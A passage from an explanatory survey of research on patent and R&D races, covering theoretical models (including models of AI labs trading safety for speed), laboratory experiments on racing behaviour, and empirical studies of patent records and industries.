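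In Vickers's sequence, the follower can jump straight to the newest technology. A 2001 model by Philippe Aghion, Christopher Harris, Peter Howitt and John Vickers instead has step-by-step innovation, in which a laggard must match the leader's technology before it can compete for the lead. Industries in this model move between being neck and neck and having a leader. Neck-and-neck firms have a strong reason to innovate, since getting ahead lets them escape close competition.

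In a simplified version, where the leader can be at most one step ahead, an industry is level more of the time if laggards catch up faster. Suppose each of two level firms has a hazard of 0.2 a year of pulling ahead, and a laggard has a hazard of 0.1 a year of catching up. Industries then leave the level state at a rate of 0.4 a year and return at 0.1, so in the long run they are level 20 percent of the time. If imitation raises the laggard's hazard to 0.4, they are level half the time.

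In the 2001 model, a little imitation usually speeds up growth because it puts more industries in the neck-and-neck state, where firms try hardest to innovate. Too much imitation slows growth because a firm gains little from pulling ahead if its rival will copy it almost immediately.

### What makes a lead last

Leaders gain from seeing their rivals' progress. In the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, halving the delay before firms learn of each other's progress also halves the largest gap at which a follower will still compete. As the delay approaches zero, the follower again quits over any gap. Firms often keep their progress secret, as they do in *Preemption Games with Private Information*. In that model, stronger patent rights do not necessarily lead firms to disclose their inventions sooner.

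Uncertainty helps a follower only if it can change who is ahead during the race. Lab B quit despite a 49.9 percent chance of winning by luck, because it had no way to take the lead before the race ended. In a race with an intermediate stage, a follower can take the lead by getting lucky and completing that stage first.

The size of the stages matters for the same reason. Vickers also solved a tug-of-war model, in which the first lab to get a set number of stages ahead wins the prize. A lab one stage ahead has a 67 percent chance of completing the next stage before its rival. The chance is 80 percent with a two-stage lead and 89 percent with a three-stage lead. If the same distance is divided into smaller stages, a given lead covers more of them, so the laggard becomes discouraged sooner. With a few large stages, it has a better chance of recovering with one success.

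In Doraszelski's model, when the loser can copy the discovery immediately and for free, both firms receive the same reward whoever makes it, so neither has a reason to lead. Each would rather let the other pay for the research, and the race becomes a waiting game in which both do too little research.

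## What changes when the prize or the danger is shared

The loser of a patent race often gets something, because rivals can copy many inventions despite the patent. The main finding of the early models was that racing firms do too much research. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) showed that this holds when the loser gets nothing, but that the excess shrinks as the loser's reward rises, and beyond some point the firms do too little research.

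### Paying the loser

Two labs again race for $30 million, paying every year until one succeeds, with the same costs and discount rate as before. Suppose $30 million is also the full value of the discovery, and the law can divide it between the winner and the loser.

| Winner gets | Loser gets | Hazard per lab, per year | Expected wait | Combined expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | nothing | 0.21 | 2.3 years | $17.3 million |
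| $25 million | $5 million | 0.15 | 3.2 years | $19.2 million |
| $20 million | $10 million | 0.10 | 5.0 years | $20.0 million |
| $15 million | $15 million | 0.06 | 8.9 years | $18.8 million |

If the labs planned their research together, each would choose a hazard of 0.10, and they choose the same hazard separately when the loser receives $10 million. At that split, being in the unfinished race is worth $10 million to a lab, the same amount it receives if its rival wins, so its rival's effort neither helps nor harms it. If the loser receives less, each lab's effort harms the other and both work too hard, while a larger payment makes each lab's effort benefit the other, so both work too little.

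Doraszelski proved that this comparison, between the loser's reward and the value of a place in the race, decides the matter whenever the two rewards add up to the discovery's full value. In one numerical example, the loser gets nothing and each firm makes about twice the effort that would be best for the pair. In another, copying is free and immediate, and each firm makes a little over half the best effort. (There the loser's reward comes on top of the winner's, whereas in the table it comes out of the winner's share.)

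A government could also get the right effort from the labs by weakening the patent. If the winner's patent were worth $13.3 million and the loser got nothing, each lab would again choose a hazard of 0.10, but it would expect to make $3.3 million instead of $10 million.

A patent office probably wouldn't know enough about costs and values to set rewards this precisely. Where society gains more than the firms do, the reward for winning should also be bigger. Doraszelski cites a 1977 study of 17 industrial innovations, in which Mansfield and colleagues put the median return at 56 percent for society and 25 percent for the innovator. The model also has only two firms, so it leaves out newcomers who might enter partly to collect the reward for losing.

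### Trading safety for speed

In the races discussed so far, hurrying can waste money, but the discovery itself hurts nobody. Economists and philosophers who model AI development add the risk of a disaster that would hit every racer, including the winner. Much of this work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report whose journal version appeared in 2016.

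In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each of n teams has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1 the race is winner-take-all, and when e is 0 the teams don't care who wins.

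In the simplest case, nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that event it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (en)

so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The table applies this formula, and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams, to a race in which μ is 1. Dropping all precautions is then worth as much as the whole range of skill.

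| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them both raise the chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the chance also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety precautions to stay in front.

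Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster rather than raise it when skill matters much more than risk-taking. With μ at 6, enmity at 0.5 and each team knowing only its own skill, the chance of disaster is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

Enmity has the same effect in this model as a small reward for losing has in Doraszelski's. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives two reasons a firm might prefer a rival's success to a disaster. Being first may bring only a modest advantage, or the disaster may threaten the economy the firm depends on.

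### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts resources toward speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

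A firm may race to build AGI even if it expects to lose money by doing so, because a disaster would hurt it whether or not it took part. Suppose AGI would earn its builder $10 billion if it worked, a disaster would cost every firm $20 billion, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. A firm that builds AGI alone expects to lose $2 billion. A firm that stays out while its rival builds it expects to lose $8 billion. If it joins the race and wins half the time, it expects to lose $5 billion. Joining is therefore better than staying out if the rival is building, although both firms would be better off if nobody built it.

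*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes similar behavior in a different model and calls the conditions that produce it the "suicide region". It argues that well-designed private liability could deter unsafe deployment. Holding back lets a firm avoid liability, though it doesn't protect the firm from a disaster that a rival causes.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that larger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers work, extra resources can improve safety in a market with few firms, because those firms have room to spend on both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore favors limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the model, if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its rivals also slow down.

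Extra competitors do not always do harm. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), one of the same economists, a race becomes dangerous as soon as there are two players, but adding more makes them less reckless. Each player in that model chooses a level of activity, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last.

### Stopping when the rival stops

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, both said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when firms with such preferences would stop.

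In one model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm continues, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk depends on how far the more advanced firm has got. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

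Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. At some level of technology, a firm would not want to continue even if its rival had stopped at the same level, because the hazard of losing everything exceeds the percentage gain in profit from going further. A firm can safely stop there, since its rival will see this and stop too, so this level is an upper limit on how far the race goes. The lower limit is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. Fudenberg and Koh proved that the more advanced firm always ends up between these two limits.

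In one of their examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows steadily (taking the model's unit of time to be a year). If the firms always divided the market equally, both limits would be 1.0 years, by which time the chance of disaster is 22 percent. If a one-year lead instead gives a firm 73 percent of the market, the limits rise to 1.9 and 3.5 years, and the chance of disaster is between 44 and 78 percent.

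News of a stop may arrive late, in which case a firm that stops falls behind its rival and remains exposed to the danger until the rival notices. If the average delay is long enough, the firms may never stop, which would make disaster certain. In an example with a hazard of 1 a year, the firms always stop eventually if news takes less than 15 years on average. Stopping can be worthwhile even with delays this long because survivors would earn profits indefinitely, so even a small chance that the rival notices in time is worth a lot.

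Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be one that never stops, whatever its rival does. With the same hazard and an average delay of two years, if each firm thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that the other is willing to stop, both race until disaster strikes. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may both stop at once or never stop. Above 17 percent, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival is too likely to hold out. When each firm puts the chance at 50 percent, two firms that are both willing to stop have at most a 4 percent chance of racing forever.

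Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can at first make firms less likely to stop, because they lose less by waiting for proof. At 8 percent trust, the firms can agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each firm would rather wait for proof, so neither stops. If it takes less than seven months, the risk of stopping first is low enough for a firm to accept.

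Information therefore has a different effect here than in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams learn about each other's skill before making a single, final choice of safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn about a decision to stop while they can still respond.

The result also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. If the technology remains dangerous afterward, the danger restrains a firm only through its rate of growth, so a high but constant danger doesn't restrain it at all. Raising the danger by the same amount everywhere then prolongs the race, because the firms have less of a future to protect.

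*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which firms can pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster can happen only when the leading technology is ahead of safety. In the equilibria the paper focuses on, firms race when the danger is low and keep pace with safety when it is high. At intermediate levels, they may do either. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, because it can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

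### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

AI labs in these models hurry partly to win and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates. Gan (2026) tried to separate these two reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three labs pass through a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts a fixed share of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

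The inputs are assumed scenarios, not estimates. Gan took most of the important ones from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the period at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan then assumed that racing labs go at full speed, with half their computing power in research, and calculated how strongly the prize must reward early arrival to make them do so. For that, a one-year head start has to multiply a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The 18 months of racing is therefore an input, and the model's result is how it compares with the 69 months under a common rule that sets one research share for all the labs to maximize their joint payoff.

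Delay reduces danger in the model because safety research continues in the meantime, and a year of that research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. If safety knowledge did not build up, slowing down would only prolong exposure to the danger, and there would be no reason to do it even under a common rule.

Under the common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.0025, which makes up for receiving their profits a month later. A racing lab accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least about 0.083. Each lab counts only a third of the danger from its own research, which accounts for 0.005 of the difference, and the contest for the prize accounts for the other 0.075. The table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both of these causes.

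| What drives the labs | Share of computing power in research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest and the uncounted danger | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The uncounted danger only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterward accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65 percent. The order matters because the effects of the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger gives three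 times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

The contest accounts for less of the gap when the assumed danger is lower. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, its share is 69 percent if Gan removes the contest first and 20 percent if second, an average of 44 percent. If the chance is below about 12 percent, the assumed racing speed no longer fits the model, because the labs would exceed it even without a contest. The model also doesn't let the labs change their research shares in response to each other during the race. Their joint payoff leaves out customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm, so the common rule sets the best pace for the labs, which may not be the best for society.

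Restraint by a single lab achieves much less. If one lab alone adopts the common rule's research share, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each lab gains as much as before from speeding up.

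If every lab published its capability findings in full and immediately, the labs would slow to the common rule's pace even without the rule. They would all work from the same frontier, so moving faster would no longer improve a lab's chance at the prize. Each lab's research would also speed up everyone's arrival and raise everyone's danger in the same proportion, so a lab choosing its own pace would weigh the two as the industry would. Free copying led to too little research in Doraszelski's race, where each firm hoped the other would pay for it. Gan's labs have no such reason to wait, because their research requires no spending and affects them only through timing and danger.

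Actual releases fall short of this ideal. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, and one that withholds some of its research can still get ahead. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out of the model.

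## Laboratory experiments and prize contests

Economists test race models by paying people to play them in a laboratory. The experimenter sets the prize, the costs and any head start, so a player can start ahead without being better at research. Experiments are therefore a good way to test the models' conflicting predictions about whether followers quit, slow down or work harder.

### Whether followers quit

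Kassab and Xie (*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, 2025) tested a version of the race by Fudenberg and colleagues in which a follower quits after falling slightly behind. In Montreal, 94 people each played ten races against randomly drawn opponents. The first to collect 16 points of knowledge won C$5. In each round a player could buy nothing, one point for C$0.05 or two points for C$0.20. If both players bought something, each got an extra point from the other's work.

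In theory, tied players each buy two points every round. A player who is two or more points behind quits at once, and the leader then buys one point a round until they win.

Effort was highest when players were level, as predicted. In the longer races they bought an average of 1.65 points a round when level, 1.47 when leading and 0.84 when following. Players with a head start won about 95 percent of the time. But players were slow to give up when following and to relax when leading.

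| Gap in points | Follower buys nothing | Follower buys two points | Leader buys two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, for any gap of two or more | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 21% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 44% |
| 4 | 53% | 31% | 51% |

At gaps of five points or more, followers bought nothing about 94 percent of the time. Preemption therefore happens in the laboratory, but it requires a bigger lead than the theory predicts. The leaders' caution makes some sense, because a leader can safely ease off only if the follower has quit.

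In the longer races, this extra fighting cost pairs 20 percent of what they could have earned when the head start was two points, and 14 percent when it was four. In theory, a race with a head start should waste no money, because the follower should never spend anything. Pairs that started level lost 27 percent, less than the predicted 38 percent, probably because one player often got ahead and the other eased off. Play moved closer to the theory in the second half of each session, so some of the early persistence was probably due to inexperience.

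An older experiment, Zizzo (2002), gave theory less support. It tested the Harris and Vickers race, in which luck affects progress and the leader should work harder than the follower. Leaders did not invest more than followers, at least when the followers were not far behind. Tied players invested more near the finish, as predicted, but this may have had little to do with being tied, because players in general invested more as they progressed. The race also did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened.

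Kassab and Xie's race involved no luck, so a follower could catch up only by outspending the leader. Luck may have kept the followers in Zizzo's experiment hopeful, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Harris and Vickers model also allows for luck.

Some players also cooperate when they can. Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could choose their research spending jointly. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started ahead or behind, but they tended to stop cooperating as they neared the finish.

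### What being level is worth

Whether level players try hardest depends on what they earn while they are level. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues varied those earnings in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2014, published in a journal in 2018). In the first of two experiments, 86 people in Zurich, mostly students, played in pairs. A player one step ahead earned 200 points a round, worth one Swiss franc, and the player behind earned nothing. Level players earned 100 points each in the version without competition and nothing in the version with full competition.

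On their turn, players chose their probability of moving up a step. A 30 percent chance cost 54 points and a 60 percent chance cost 216. Players who were behind got an extra 30 percentage points for free, to represent imitation.

In games with a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, full competition raised level players' probability of buying from about 28 to 38 percent and lowered laggards' from about 30 to 24 percent. Level players therefore tried harder than laggards only under full competition, when being level paid badly. In games with an 80 percent chance of ending after each round, full competition lowered laggards' probability of buying further, from about 26 to 15 percent. A laggard in a short game with full competition has little reason to catch up, since the game will probably end before the laggard earns anything.

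These results fit the step-by-step models well. They don't reveal whether leaders work harder, because leaders in this experiment could not invest.

In the second experiment, 118 people played in pairs for 50 rounds, taking turns to invest regardless of who was ahead. Full competition produced more inequality and more progress than no competition. It reduced the share of time that pairs spent level by about 10 percentage points and raised the technology level reached by the better player from 11.7 to about 13.5 steps. Still, the players were no more than one step apart in about 80 percent of observations.

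Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races with a series of prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes in the set-up determine whether rivals keep competing or one becomes an entrenched leader. Players in the experiment responded to these changes far less than the theory predicts, and one player became entrenched in most versions. This gives some laboratory support to the claim that winners keep winning.

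Investment was again highest when rivals were close. An earlier version, *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (2006), argued that this had little to do with rivalry. It explained the pattern with a model in which people choose better options more often than worse ones but still make mistakes.

### Guessing too soon

Players in these experiments could speed up only by paying more, but a scientist can also speed up by checking less. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) gave students at Arizona State University a grid of 25 covered tiles and asked whether more of them were yellow or blue. Before guessing, a player could uncover tiles at a rate of one per second. A correct guess earned a point, worth 15 cents, and a wrong guess lost a point.

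In Tiokhin and Derex's experiment, some players worked alone, while others competed against the recorded performance of an earlier player and scored nothing if that player had already guessed correctly. The researchers planned for up to 260 participants and fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

If a player has probability p of being right and the rival has probability q, guessing first earns the player 2p − 1 points on average. Guessing second earns (2p − 1)(1 − q), because the second guess counts only if the first was wrong. Tiokhin and Derex calculate that when a player has uncovered six yellow tiles and one blue, there is an 88 percent chance that yellow is the majority. Guessing yellow before the rival guesses then earns 0.76 points on average. Uncovering all 25 tiles would make the player certain of the answer, but if a rival who is right 90 percent of the time guesses first,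 the player earns only 0.1 points on average.

Competition made players guess with less information, which made them less accurate. In another version, players had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, so they could respond to competition by working faster. Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that they did, although the data were not precise enough to rule it out.

This weakens the usual argument for racing, that it leads to earlier discoveries. If researchers save time by collecting less evidence, the public gets an earlier result that is more likely to be wrong.

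Whether one player's haste makes a rival hasty depends on what happens after a careless first move. In the tile game, the point could still be won after a wrong guess, so the best reply to a very hasty rival was to take more time. In the game reported in *Rivals in the dark*, people sampled uncertain options while a competitor could take the better one at any moment. Simulations showed that searching very little is sensible against rivals who choose quickly, and people searched far less than they did when alone.

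### An experiment on an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a more dangerous kind of haste. They paired people online and asked each to play a company in a race for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI. The main analysis covers 338 of the 340 people who finished the experiment.

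In each round, a player moved one step by choosing "safe" or one and a half steps by choosing "unsafe", which also had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone farthest won 100 units, worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

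Two players who always chose safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose unsafe could expect 61 units each if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent. But a player could beat an always-safe rival with one unsafe choice, which in a nine-round race (the average length) carried a 10 percent risk of a setback even when the maximum risk was 90 percent.

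After the first round, the group facing a maximum risk of 60 percent and the group facing 90 percent both chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the 90 percent group would be more careful. People's choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how they would play.

The researchers later added the 10 percent group, which chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than the others. Some of that difference may come from who took part. South Africans made up 69 percent of this group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group, and the difference in unsafe choices is not statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics.

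The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses the researchers had not planned, and it is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was behind was associated with 34 percent higher odds of choosing unsafe next. This association is barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant without players' first moves. When the player had just chosen unsafe and the rival safe, being behind was associated with slightly lower odds of choosing unsafe again. A simpler analysis, which assumes that position matters equally in all these situations, shows no tendency for trailing players to take more risks.

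The rival's last move was a better predictor. Players whose rival had just chosen unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing unsafe themselves, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. Part of this association may reflect lasting differences between pairs, because it is much weaker and no longer clearly significant in an analysis that gives each pair its own baseline.

The experiment also leaves out a danger that most models of AI races include, a disaster that harms everyone. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who was losing had little to fear from taking risks. A company that expects to be harmed whoever wins might behave differently.

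### Small stakes and known rules

A follower in Montreal who kept competing at full effort for three rounds spent 60 Canadian cents. People may pay that much to avoid giving in, whereas a firm in the same position could go bankrupt. Small stakes therefore probably make followers look more stubborn than they would be in business. But managers spend other people's money and may lose their jobs if they abandon a project, which could make them more stubborn than students.

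In most of these races, the players also knew the prize, the cost of each step and exactly how far ahead or behind they were, which real competitors have to guess. Nobody had to work out whether the problem was solvable or which approach to try. The experiments therefore test how people respond to a known gap, but not whether firms can tell that they are behind.

### Adding rivals

Theory predicts fairly well how the number of competitors affects spending. Aghion and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment by Isaac and Reynolds in which players chose their spending once, as in Loury's model. With more contestants, each player spent less, but total spending rose. In simple lottery contests, however, players commonly spend more than theory predicts, and often more than the prize is worth.

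Programming contests offer evidence from skilled people doing difficult work. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied 9,661 contests on TopCoder, where elite software developers compete to write algorithms. These contests are closer to tournaments than to races, since the quality of the solution matters. TopCoder often ran several contests on the same problem at once, which let the researchers compare contests with different numbers of competitors.

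Scores fell at every level when there were more competitors, and high scores fell by more points than low ones. Boudreau and colleagues attribute this to weaker incentives, because each competitor has less chance of winning. But more competitors also make more attempts, and the best score fell less than the rest.

Which effect is larger depends on the problem. Suppose doubling the number of competitors from 10 to 20 makes each one 5 percent less effective. On a routine problem, where scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the expected best score falls only slightly, from 90.9 to 90.5. On a hard problem, where each competitor starts with a 5 percent chance of finding an excellent solution, the chance that at least one finds it rises from 40 to 62 percent.

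Boudreau and colleagues found that adding competitors improved the best result only on highly uncertain problems. In these contests, those were problems that drew on several fields and had no standard method. Adding competitors also reduced effort less on such problems.

The strongest competitors might work harder when more rivals enter a contest. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an earlier theory in which every competitor makes less effort as others enter. More entrants raise the score that an expert has to beat, which can give the expert a reason to work harder.

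## What patent records and industry studies show

Patent races are hard to study outside the laboratory because a patent identifies the winner but usually doesn't show whether anyone else was competing. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, got around this for American patents by looking for the losers in the patent office's paperwork.

### Finding the losers

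The US Patent Office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so a second firm can file for the same invention without knowing about the first application. An application's claims set out what the patent would cover. If an earlier application already describes what the second firm is claiming, the examiner rejects those claims and cites the earlier filing. Thompson and Kuhn counted two applications as a race when the firms filed within 18 months of each other and an examiner rejected claims in one because of the other.

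To find pairs of competing applications, researchers ran software over 4.2 million documents from patent examiners, looking for the standard wording of a rejection. In one pair, Cardiac Pacemakers filed in April 2005 for a way of detecting events in the heart, and Pacesetter filed for something similar eight months later. The examiner rejected part of Pacesetter's application, but both companies got patents. By contrast, the founder of the camera maker GoPro lost many of his claims for a wrist harness to a 1982 patent. That was not a race, because anyone could have looked up the earlier patent.

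American law still favored the first to invent during this period, so a firm that filed second could win by proving an earlier invention date. Few tried, since the proceeding typically cost more than $650,000 in legal fees. In fiscal 2007, the second filer won the patent in only seven such cases.

Thompson and Kuhn found that 10 to 11 percent of patents were part of patent races. In 2005 the share was 15.7 percent in computing, 13 percent in communications, 10.1 percent in semiconductors and 4.9 percent in biotechnology.

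These figures leave out every race in which a competitor quit before filing, which is what the preemption models predict a follower will do. They also leave out applications that firms withdrew before publication, because those stay secret. But some of the firms counted probably didn't know they had a rival, so they weren't knowingly racing. Applicants also tend to claim more than they expect to be granted, and two overbroad claims can overlap even when the inventions differ. Still, the paired patents are far more similar in wording than other patents in the same class, so most of the overlap is probably real.

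### What the loser keeps

About two thirds of the losers in these records still got a patent, whereas the loser gets nothing in the simplest patent-race models. Two firms rarely claim exactly the same thing. The first to file gets whatever both claimed, and the second can keep the rest of its own claims.

The loser's patent is usually narrower and issued later. To get past the examiner, losers added an average of 15 more words to their main claim than winners did, and extra words usually add conditions. Losing patents also took 0.7 years longer to issue. In slides from 2019, Thompson and Kuhn contrast "Winner Takes All" in theory with "Winner Takes More" in practice.

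The remaining third of losers abandoned their applications, but some winners did too. In the 2017 paper, the winners' rate is about 12 percent in the general description of races and 17.9 percent in races where the firms filed within six months of each other. Thompson said in a press release from MIT Sloan, his business school, that losers are almost three times as likely to abandon an invention. That fits the 12 percent rate, but if the rate is 17.9 percent, losers are less than twice as likely.

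If losers would otherwise have given up as often as winners do, then in roughly 15 to 21 of every 100 races the loser got no patent because it came second. By this rough measure, about four in five races that reach the patent office are not winner-take-all.

A narrow patent could still be almost worthless, and a count of patents would not show this. Renewals offer a partial check, because owners must keep paying fees to hold a patent in force. Winners and losers both paid the first fee about 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for patents in general. By the second fee, winners were only 3.8 percentage points more likely to have kept their patents. The losing patents that survived therefore seem to have been worth something, though many of the weakest had already dropped out.

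### What the winner does next

To measure the effect of winning, Thompson and Kuhn looked only at firms that had filed within six months of each other. In such a short time, something as minor as a patent attorney's illness could decide who filed first. The winning and losing firms had similar revenue, assets and staff numbers, although winning patents listed slightly more inventors.

Winners of patent races did 14 percent more follow-up research than losers and were 11 percent more likely to do any. Thompson and Kuhn measured this by counting later patents in which a firm cited its own patent from the race. The winners' later patents also stayed closer in wording to the original than the losers' did, which suggests that the losers were inventing around the winner's patent, looking for a different technical route to a similar result.

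Thompson and Kuhn regard 14 percent as a minimum because the comparison includes only races in which both firms got patents, which leaves out losers who gave up altogether. But we can't tell from the figure how much of the gap between winners and losers comes from winners doing more research and how much from losers doing less. Racing may only have moved research from one firm to the other.

Winning a race had no measurable effect on a firm's total research spending or its profits. In most models each firm has a single project, but a large company has hundreds and wins some races while losing others.

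### Whether winners keep winning

The 100 firms with the most patents won about half of their close races. Their records looked much like repeated coin tosses, except that very good and very bad records were even rarer than they would be by chance. Thompson and Kuhn suggest that firms on a losing streak invest more or drop out.

This is weak evidence against the claim that winners keep winning, because the sample contains only close finishes. It would leave out any race in which a much better firm finished years ahead of its rivals, or in which the rivals never filed.

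Schroth and Szalay studied whether money gives firms a lasting advantage in patent races. They used citations between American drug patents to identify races and compared the competing firms' cash. A firm was more likely to win if it had more cash, and less likely if its rivals did. Cash became more important from the mid-1980s through the 1990s, which Schroth and Szalay attribute to strength becoming concentrated in fewer established firms. Another version of the study, *The Role of Financing Constraints in Patent Races*, covers patents awarded between 1975 and 1999. It explains that money might matter because outside investors cannot check how hard a firm is working on its research, which gives a firm with its own money an advantage over one that has to raise it.

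A successful drug brings in cash, so winning one race could help a firm win the next. The evidence for this is indirect, because having good scientists could explain both a firm's cash and its wins. The finding about rivals' cash also follows partly automatically, since anything that raises one firm's chance of winning a race must lower somebody else's.

Hong (2024), in *Beyond the finish line*, argues that firms pursue more innovation after losing a patent race than after winning one, because of their managers' concerns. This is compatible with Thompson and Kuhn's 14 percent figure, which covers only research that follows directly from the contested patent, so a firm might give up on one invention and work harder on its others.

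### Whether rivals react to each other

The models differ on whether the leader or the follower works harder. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) tested this on makers of computer disk drives and found that firms trailing the leader innovated more. The result fits Reinganum's argument that an incumbent has less reason to replace its own product, and goes against the models in which a follower gets discouraged.

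Lerner allowed for differences in technological opportunity, access to finance and the turnover of firms. The effect was weaker among companies that made drives for their own use and when there were many entrants. Companies have less reason to watch a particular rival in those situations, so this pattern supports rivalry as an explanation. But the effect could also occur without rivalry, because a firm that has just taken the lead has probably just released a better drive and might need time to develop another.

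Followers can innovate more without taking over the market. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tested a racing model on disk drives from 1977 to 1997 and found that leaders kept their lead in mature generations. Small firms sold their own drives when they pioneered a new generation or improved a young one, but licensed their improvements in mature generations. So in this industry, a newcomer had its best chance when the technology changed.

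Drug companies are the textbook example of firms in a patent race. Squibb patented captopril, a blood-pressure drug, in 1977, and by the late 1990s there were at least a dozen drugs of the same type, known as ACE inhibitors. Critics saw such copycat drugs as a sign that companies were wasting money racing each other.

Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing to Invest?*, tested whether drug research works like a patent race, using confidential data from 10 large drug companies. Cockburn gives a fuller account in *Risk & Return* (1999), a collection from Britain's Office of Health Economics, where he compares a patent race to the Klondike gold rush. If drug research works this way, companies should all raise their spending when one announces a discovery, and each discovery should leave fewer for the others.

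The data covered 20 years of spending on narrowly defined research programs at five American and five European companies, which together did about a quarter of the world's drug research. Cockburn and Henderson tracked the 100 most cited papers in the life sciences each year to identify discoveries that might have started a race. They measured success by counting the patents a company filed in at least two of the United States, Europe and Japan.

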